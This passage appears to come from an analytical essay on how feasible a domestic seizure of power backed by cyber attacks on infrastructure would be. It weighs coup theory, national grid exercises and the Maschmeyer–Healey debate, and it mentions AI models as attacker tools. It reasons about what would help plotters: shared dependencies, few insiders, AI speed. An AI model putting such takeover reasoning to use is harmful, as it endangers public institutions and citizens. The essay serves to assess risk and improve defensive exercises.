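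The numbers are invented, but the logic applies generally. If most officers believe the coup has a 70 percent chance of success, they join, and it probably succeeds because they joined. If they believe the chance is 30 percent, they stay loyal and the coup collapses.

Plotters therefore try to make victory look inevitable. According to a review in *Australian Outlook*, Singh calls this "making a fact", which can mean bluffing senior officers into thinking most of the army has already changed sides. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* that early claims of control are usually premature and meant to be self-fulfilling. When governments had a monopoly on broadcasting, plotters could make such a claim by seizing the main station.

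A broadcast works better than a private message because each officer knows that the others have heard it too. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh's argument draws on research into this shared awareness, which theorists call common knowledge.

Critics think Singh overstates the role of information. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that several coups, including the 2016 attempt in Turkey, failed even though the plotters controlled national broadcasting. So a convincing broadcast may help but not be enough. Singh's cases are military coups, and he found that those led by higher-ranking officers succeeded more often. A small group that had software but no military rank would have to convince officers who had never taken orders from it.

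### Whom the disruption helps

There is a fairly strong case that disruption helps plotters in the first hours. In the power-struggle exercises, the defenders relied mainly on public statements, protests, court cases and coalitions of politicians, and most of these need working communications. Disruption could keep a legislature from assembling to condemn a takeover, or keep a president from reaching the army and contradicting a false claim that it has defected.

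But the plotters also need to be heard. In the example above, officers who start out believing that a coup has a 30 percent chance of succeeding will stay loyal unless something changes their minds, and losing telephone service won't. Everyone would notice the blackout, which might make the attackers look powerful, but it wouldn't show who they were. RAND's players suspected China, terrorists and a rogue AI before they knew who was responsible.

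The plotters would do better if they kept a working channel while everyone else lost theirs, but failures that spread from one service to another are hard to confine to one side. A group that was suddenly the only one able to broadcast would also reveal itself. The blackout would also give reluctant officers an excuse to wait, since they wouldn't have to object to an order that never arrived. In the Democracy Futures game, by contrast, generals could slow the president only by asking him questions, and he fired them for it.

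The public might plausibly also turn against the plotters, whose own supporters would lose water, heating and access to money. Participants in the Democracy Futures Project thought public opinion could limit abuses of power, but none of these exercises tested how people would respond to a blackout they blamed on their new rulers.

On balance, the research on coups suggests that a long, general blackout would be a poor way to win over officials and soldiers, though a short disruption could still delay the response to a takeover that had other support.

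No public exercise appears to combine an attack on infrastructure with a domestic seizure of power, though governments may have run one in secret, and a small one would be easy to miss. RAND's *Defending the Homeland Against Critical Infrastructure Attacks* (2024) describes a partly similar scenario, a hypothetical campaign against seven kinds of infrastructure that is meant to constrain American decision-making and disrupt military deployment. But it is a written case study rather than an exercise, and the attacker isn't trying to replace the government.

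Organisers could run a combined exercise without a cyber range. They could repeat the same power struggle several times, with communications working in some runs and failing for everyone in others. People who don't know which side the organisers expect to win could play the officers. The organisers could then record how long each side took to reach the commanders, and whom the commanders obeyed.

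## How much exercise evidence should change a feasibility estimate

No public exercise has tested all six conditions for a seizure-day attack at once, so the evidence has to be matched to each condition separately. The table separates large national exercises, such as GridEx and Cyber Storm, from smaller tests in which people attacked a network, restarted a grid or simulated a struggle for power.

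| Condition | Large national exercises | Smaller tests | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Scripted outcome: the attackers are already inside | Measured outcome: a red team controlled much of one federal organisation's network | Access to many unrelated organisations |
| Concealment | Scripted outcome: nobody stops the attackers beforehand | Measured outcome: the same red team stayed hidden for at least five months | Hiding at many organisations while police and intelligence agencies may be looking |
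| Timing | Scripted outcome: exercise control releases the injects together | Nothing | Starting the effects together on machines with different owners |
| Spread | Scripted outcomes, plus observed responses such as participants' doubts about backup data links | Measured outcomes on small test grids | Failures crossing between industries after a purely cyber attack |
| Duration | Scripted outcomes of weeks or a month | Measured outcomes, from about 15 minutes on a virtual grid to a week on Plum Island that the red team partly steered | Overlapping outages at the institutions able to resist |
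| Advantage | Nothing | Observed responses in exercises about contested power | The same choices during a blackout |

Nearly every measured outcome comes from a single organisation or small network. In exercises that cover whole countries, most outcomes are scripted. Exercises provide the least evidence about timing, because even in Locked Shields the organisers set the timetable and built the machines.

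### Damage after the attackers are in position

Most national scenarios begin once the attackers have reach, concealment and timing. GridEx VI started earlier, with the adversaries' reconnaissance, but its planners had already decided that the attack would go ahead. The chance of a successful seizure-day attack has two parts:

P(success) = P(attackers get into position) × P(the attack achieves its purpose, given that they do)

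National exercises assume that the attackers already have access, so they are evidence only about how badly services would fail once they do. Suppose someone puts the chance that attackers gain the access they need at 5 percent, and the chance that services would then fail badly at 20 percent, which makes 1 percent overall. If several after-action reports persuade them to raise the second figure to 40 percent, their overall estimate should rise to 2 percent. If they forget that the scenario assumed access, they might report 40 percent, which is twenty times too high.

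These figures are invented, but the mistake is easy to make because an after-action report describes a national emergency in detail and includes only a sentence or two on how the attackers got in.

### How many institutions must fail together

Suppose plotters want to disable ten institutions, and each attack has an 80 percent chance of working. If the attacks succeed or fail independently of each other, all ten work only 11 percent of the time (0.8^10). But if any seven would be enough, the chances of exactly seven, eight, nine and ten successes add up:

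P(at least seven) = 0.201 + 0.302 + 0.268 + 0.107 ≈ 0.88

The same attackers have an 11 percent or an 88 percent chance of success, depending on how many institutions they need to disable.

Suppose instead that none of the ten institutions can work without one shared service, and that the plotters have a 30 percent chance of disabling it. All ten then fail together 30 percent of the time. The next table compares this with independent attacks at several levels of difficulty. All the inputs are invented.

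| Situation | All ten fail | At least seven fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent attacks, each 80% likely to work | 11% | 88% |
| Ten independent attacks, each 50% likely to work | 0.1% | 17% |
| Ten independent attacks, each 30% likely to work | 0.0006% | 1% |
| One shared dependency, 30% likely to fail | 30% | 30% |

In the last two rows, each institution has the same 30 percent chance of failing. All ten fail about once in 170,000 attempts if the attacks are independent, but about once in three if the institutions share a dependency. A shared dependency helps plotters most when they need every institution down, or when they are unlikely to succeed against any given institution. If each attack is easy and seven successes are enough, the plotters would do better to attack the institutions separately.

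The result also depends on timing. If each attack has an 80 percent chance of working, but only three-quarters of the successful ones cause an outage during the hours that matter, each attack has a 60 percent chance of causing a timely outage. The chance of at least seven timely outages then falls from 88 percent to 38 percent. Some institutions may also be indispensable. If one particular institution has to be among the seven, the chance falls from 88 percent to 73 percent, even with perfect timing.

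Exercises provide little evidence about the two inputs that matter most here, the number of institutions that must fail and how independent they are of one another. The number depends on which institutions can act for the others, for example whether a regional government could rally resistance while the national one was silent, and that is a matter of law and loyalty. Independence depends on contracts, cable routes and shared software, which the owners could check without holding an exercise. The GridEx VII participants' doubts about their data links are useful because they identify something that should be checked.

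### How far one result should move an estimate

Under Bayes' rule, how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a claim depends on how much more often the evidence would appear if the claim were true than if it were false.

Call a country fragile if attackers who were already in position could stop most of its essential services for a day, and robust if they couldn't. Suppose someone starts with a 5 percent probability that their country is fragile. They then learn that services broke down in a national exercise. Because the organisers wanted to overwhelm the players, a breakdown would appear in 95 percent of such exercises in a fragile country and in 85 percent of them in a robust one. The new probability is

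(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.85) ≈ 0.056

or 5.6 percent. The breakdown has hardly changed anything.

An unscripted test could do much more. If it would cause a breakdown in 60 percent of fragile countries but only 10 percent of robust ones, the same calculation gives

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.24

or 24 percent. The scripted breakdown multiplies the odds of fragility by about 1.12 and the unscripted one multiplies them by 6. It would take about sixteen scripted breakdowns to match a single unscripted one, even if the sixteen exercises were independent of each other.

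The percentages are made up, but the two figures for a scripted exercise are probably close, since organisers who set out to break the grid should produce a breakdown on almost any grid.

A good result from such an exercise would be more informative. If the script left players some chance of keeping services running, and they did, the probability of fragility in this example would fall from 5 percent to 1.7 percent, because that result would be three times as common in a robust country as in a fragile one. Organisers have little reason to publicise such a result, since the scenario looks too gentle when players cope easily. But a report of which organisations kept working despite the script, and how, would give outsiders some of the evidence they now lack.

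CISA's five-month assessment was unscripted, but its result is weaker evidence about a country than about the one organisation it covered, because even a robust country has some badly defended organisations. Suppose a red team would get the same result 90 percent of the time in a fragile country and 60 percent of the time in a robust one. The result would then raise a 5 percent probability of fragility to 7.3 percent. Assessing twenty randomly chosen organisations and publishing how many the red team controlled would be far more useful than assessing one more volunteer.

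The plotters must also get into position to exploit any fragility. If they have a 10 percent chance of getting into position, raising the probability of fragility from 5 to 24 percent raises the chance of a day-long national outage from 0.5 to 2.4 percent. This estimate doesn't cover whether the outage would help them take power.

### Speed, intensity and control

Research on real cyber operations offers another way to judge whether the six conditions can hold together. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer argues that attackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Speed is how quickly an operation produces effects after it starts. Intensity combines the severity of those effects with the number of targets they hit. Control is the attackers' command of the systems they have entered and of the effects of their actions.

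Hackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity of effects and control because they work in secret through systems that somebody else designed. They have to find a weakness, use it to gain access, and keep that access without being noticed until the system does what they want. Working faster leaves less time to study the system, so mistakes and discovery become more likely. Hitting more targets gives more people a chance to notice. Greater control takes longer and usually means fewer or less sensitive targets. Maschmeyer concludes that attackers can maximise at most two of the three, and that most operations are too slow, too weak or too unreliable to achieve much politically.

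He tests this on five disruptive operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, using forensic reports, leaked documents and interviews with 23 people in Ukraine. The clearest comparison is between two pieces of malware from 2017, NotPetya and BadRabbit, which shared most of their code. NotPetya took six months to develop and spread by itself. BadRabbit took twelve months, and its makers gave up automatic spreading and made its damage reversible. This gave them more control over the malware, but it hit only about 200 targets, with 65 percent of its victims in Russia, and caused brief, inconsequential disruption. Stuxnet, the older malware that sabotaged an Iranian nuclear plant, took about five years to develop. An antivirus company in Belarus discovered it after it had spread, apparently by accident, far beyond the plant.

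Maschmeyer chose this conflict because he expected the trade-off to be weakest there. Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, many Ukrainian plants used Russian technology, and the main hacking group had years to practise. These advantages strengthen his argument, since a small group of plotters would seldom have them all. But five operations are a small sample, and he attributes four of them to the same group.

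A seizure-day attack needs both great intensity and great control, because it has to stop many institutions at a chosen hour and leave the plotters able to communicate and govern. By Maschmeyer's account, such an operation would be extremely slow to prepare, and defenders would probably discover it early. To see why slowness matters so much, suppose each organisation has a 2 percent chance per month of finding the intruders, and one discovery exposes the whole plan.

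| Organisations entered | Months in hiding | Chance that nobody finds the intruders |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 48% |
| 10 | 12 | 9% |
| 10 | 1 | 82% |

The 2 percent figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that discoveries are independent of one another. It shows how adding targets makes plotters more likely to be discovered, and how much working faster would reduce that risk.

Maschmeyer (2023), in *A new and better quiet option?*, separates three strategies of subversion, which he calls manipulation, erosion and overthrow, and finds that cyber operations can carry out only erosion. Regime change is the largest shift in power that traditional subversion can achieve, and he writes that cyber operations alone "are likely incapable of such effects".

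### Replies to the trade-off

Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who has twice worked on cyber policy in the White House, accepts that the trade-off exists but doubts that it limits attackers as much as Maschmeyer thinks. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022), he points to what he calls "one-to-multitude" attacks, in which one operation reaches a huge number of victims through something they share. For example, Russian intelligence gained access to 18,000 organisations by compromising the software company SolarWinds, and exploited more than a hundred of them.

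This shared dependency, also seen in the earlier example, is the best reason to think that a small group could reach many systems. Healey also imagines the intruders restarting every infected system at a chosen moment, as a threat. If that had worked, it would have solved the problem of timing too, but not the problem of duration, since most computers come back from a restart within minutes.

Maschmeyer (2022) replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that a larger operation does not necessarily bring a larger benefit. The more systems an operation affects, the more likely it is to escape the attackers' control and the harder it becomes to say which of their goals it serves. He asks how a state could burn down the internet to hurt a rival without hurting itself as much. This problem would be worse for plotters than for a foreign state, because plotters intend to govern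 the country they are disrupting.

Healey's earlier work also counts against the seizure-day claim. He observed in 2013 that cyber incidents so far had been either widespread but fleeting or persistent but narrow. A fleeting attack could perhaps be enough for a group that needed only two hours of confusion, but keeping the police and the army silent for two days would take an attack that was both widespread and persistent, which nobody had carried out by then.

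Healey wants to add secrecy as a fourth variable because some attackers care much less about it than others. Maschmeyer answers that secrecy is a precondition, and that the effort of maintaining it creates the trade-off. The disagreement hardly matters for estimating the chance of a seizure-day attack, because concealment is already a separate condition in that estimate. Plotters would need to stay hidden only until the attack began.

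Healey and Maschmeyer also disagree about how much weight the historical record deserves. Healey suggests that states have held back because the stakes were low, and that a government fearing for its survival might take bigger risks. Plotters who expect prison if they fail might do so too. Maschmeyer replies that an attacker who drops all restraint still has to make an unfamiliar system do a particular thing at a particular time. This seems right when the attacker needs control. Recklessness makes it easier to cause a disaster, but it does little to help a group that has to choose which institutions fail and keep its own telephones working.

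Nitro Zeus, the most ambitious plan that Healey and Maschmeyer discuss, was never carried out. The United States prepared it to shut down Iran's air defences, communications and power grid in the event of war. Healey cites it as a case in which cyber operations would have supported open warfare. Maschmeyer notes that nobody can know which of its aims it would have achieved. Like an exercise script, it shows what capable planners thought worth attempting. Even those planners intended it to accompany conventional military force, which a small group wouldn't have.

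A commentary on the defence website War on the Rocks argues that US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, takes weeks or months over operations that could contribute to a crisis within hours. It attributes the delay to an organisation modelled on the patient habits of an intelligence agency, not to the technology. If that is right, some of the slowness in the record comes from large bureaucracies, and a small group that answered to nobody could move faster. But the group would also lack a bureaucracy's thousands of staff, years of intelligence on its targets and legal protection for its hackers.

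AI is the hardest part of the argument to settle. In 2021 Maschmeyer expected it to help attackers control large operations and help defenders detect them, so the trade-off would probably remain. Healey objected that new technology has often favoured attackers, and that only a handful of well-funded defenders can afford AI defences. Maschmeyer answered that technology might change how much each trade-off matters but was unlikely to remove it.

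Both could be right, because the theory describes how attackers divide their ability but doesn't fix the total, so they could get better at everything and still face a trade-off. If attackers had 15 points to divide between speed, intensity and control, they couldn't carry out a seizure-day attack that needed at least 6 points for each, or 18 in total. If AI gave them 20 points, they could carry out the attack, though they would still have to give up some speed to gain control.

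The tests of AI models on simulated networks suggest that the total has grown since the two men wrote. But those tests measured how quickly a model could take control of a network, not whether it could predict how a water system or an army headquarters would respond to interference. Maschmeyer's case study has a similar gap. The five operations he studied gave him no chance to test one of his four hypotheses, that increasing speed reduces intensity and control. The effect of fast AI attackers depends most on that hypothesis.

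### The case that exercises understate the danger

The best argument that exercises make a seizure-day attack look harder than it is rests on the fact that the attackers in GridEx and Cyber Storm are outsiders. Plotters with helpers in the right offices could get access without breaking in and learn how a system behaves from the people who run it, and the helpers could explain away alarms. This would ease the constraints that Maschmeyer describes. He says that cyber operations are most likely to be useful when attackers combine them with traditional subversion, which has always relied on people inside the target.

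Recruiting insiders risks exposing the plot. If plotters approach ten people and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting them, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95^10). A few well-placed volunteers would therefore be much more useful to them than a large network of recruits. The insider argument is strongest for a group that already holds senior positions and weakest for a handful of outsiders with good software.

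Exercises may also miss the weakest organisations, because taking part is voluntary and takes staff time. Manny Cancel of the E-ISAC told ASIS International that state, local and cooperative utilities have limited cybersecurity capabilities. If the utilities that stay away are less prepared than those that take part, the exercise results will overstate how well the industry would respond. This gap has narrowed. According to SecurityWeek, participation by smaller utilities and Canadian partners rose at GridEx VIII, as earlier exercise reports had recommended. But the institutions that matter most on the day of a seizure include courts, legislatures and broadcasters, which the electricity industry has no reason to test in its exercises.

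The third part of this case is that an attacker using many copies of an AI model could respond to defenders at forty sites at once and at any hour. Human red teams can also adapt to defenders, as DARPA's did on Plum Island, but only where they have enough people. In distributed play, the organisers release injects on a timetable that people can follow, with breaks between rounds. A player who copes with an inject every twenty minutes may not cope with an opponent who reacts within seconds. No organiser of a national exercise has yet published a test of this, so any estimate of the effect's size is a guess.

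### The case that exercises overstate the danger

The argument that exercises overstate feasibility relies less on guesses about technology. Scenario writers give the attackers their access, which may be the hardest thing for real plotters to get. The 5 percent chance of getting into position used earlier may be much too low or too high, but any realistic estimate has to be below the 100 percent built into a scripted exercise.

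The scenarios also include physical attacks. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) lists drones and military threats among the features of the latest scenario, and Utility Dive links the industry's worry about drones to Iran's use of them in the war that began in February 2026. A small group of domestic plotters would not have such weapons, so an estimate of what they could do should exclude every outage that required them.

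Improvised repair is also hard to represent in an exercise. In a discussion, a player can say that crews would switch the equipment by hand, but the exercise moves on to the next scripted event whether or not this would have restored power. On Plum Island, where people could try switching by hand, it did restore power. Real staff would also have stronger motives than players. An engineer whose family has no heating during a real blackout will try things that aren't in the plan.

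Some of these corrections could be smaller than they look. Staff can improvise only with working equipment and colleagues they can reach. Removing the physical attacks from a scenario might still leave much of the outage if the malware alone would have caused it.

The two cases mostly concern different conditions, so they don't simply cancel out. Insiders and AI mainly affect whether attackers can get into position, while physical attacks and improvised repair affect how much damage follows. For example, a reader of after-action reports might estimate a 60 percent chance of a day-long national outage once attackers are in position. Leaving out the physical attacks might lower this to 30 percent, and allowing for improvised repair might lower it further, to 20 percent. If attackers have a 5 percent chance of getting into position, the overall chance of the outage is 1 percent. If insiders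 or AI tripled that 5 percent, the overall chance would triple to 3 percent.

All of these inputs are invented, and different ones will give a different answer. In the example, national exercises provide evidence only for the figures of 60, 30 and 20 percent. Evidence for the tripling would have to come from red-team assessments, tests of AI models and the history of insider betrayal, even if GridEx doubled in size again.

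A version of the scenario in which some of the attackers' break-ins fail would be a useful and fairly inexpensive addition to GridEx IX in 2027. The GridEx VIII report includes improvements planned for that exercise, according to the American Public Power Association. Planners could base the failure rate on real red-team assessments and draw the failures at random on the day, so that neither they nor the players knew in advance which utilities the attack would reach. After several runs, they could report how the size of the outage changed with the number of successful break-ins.
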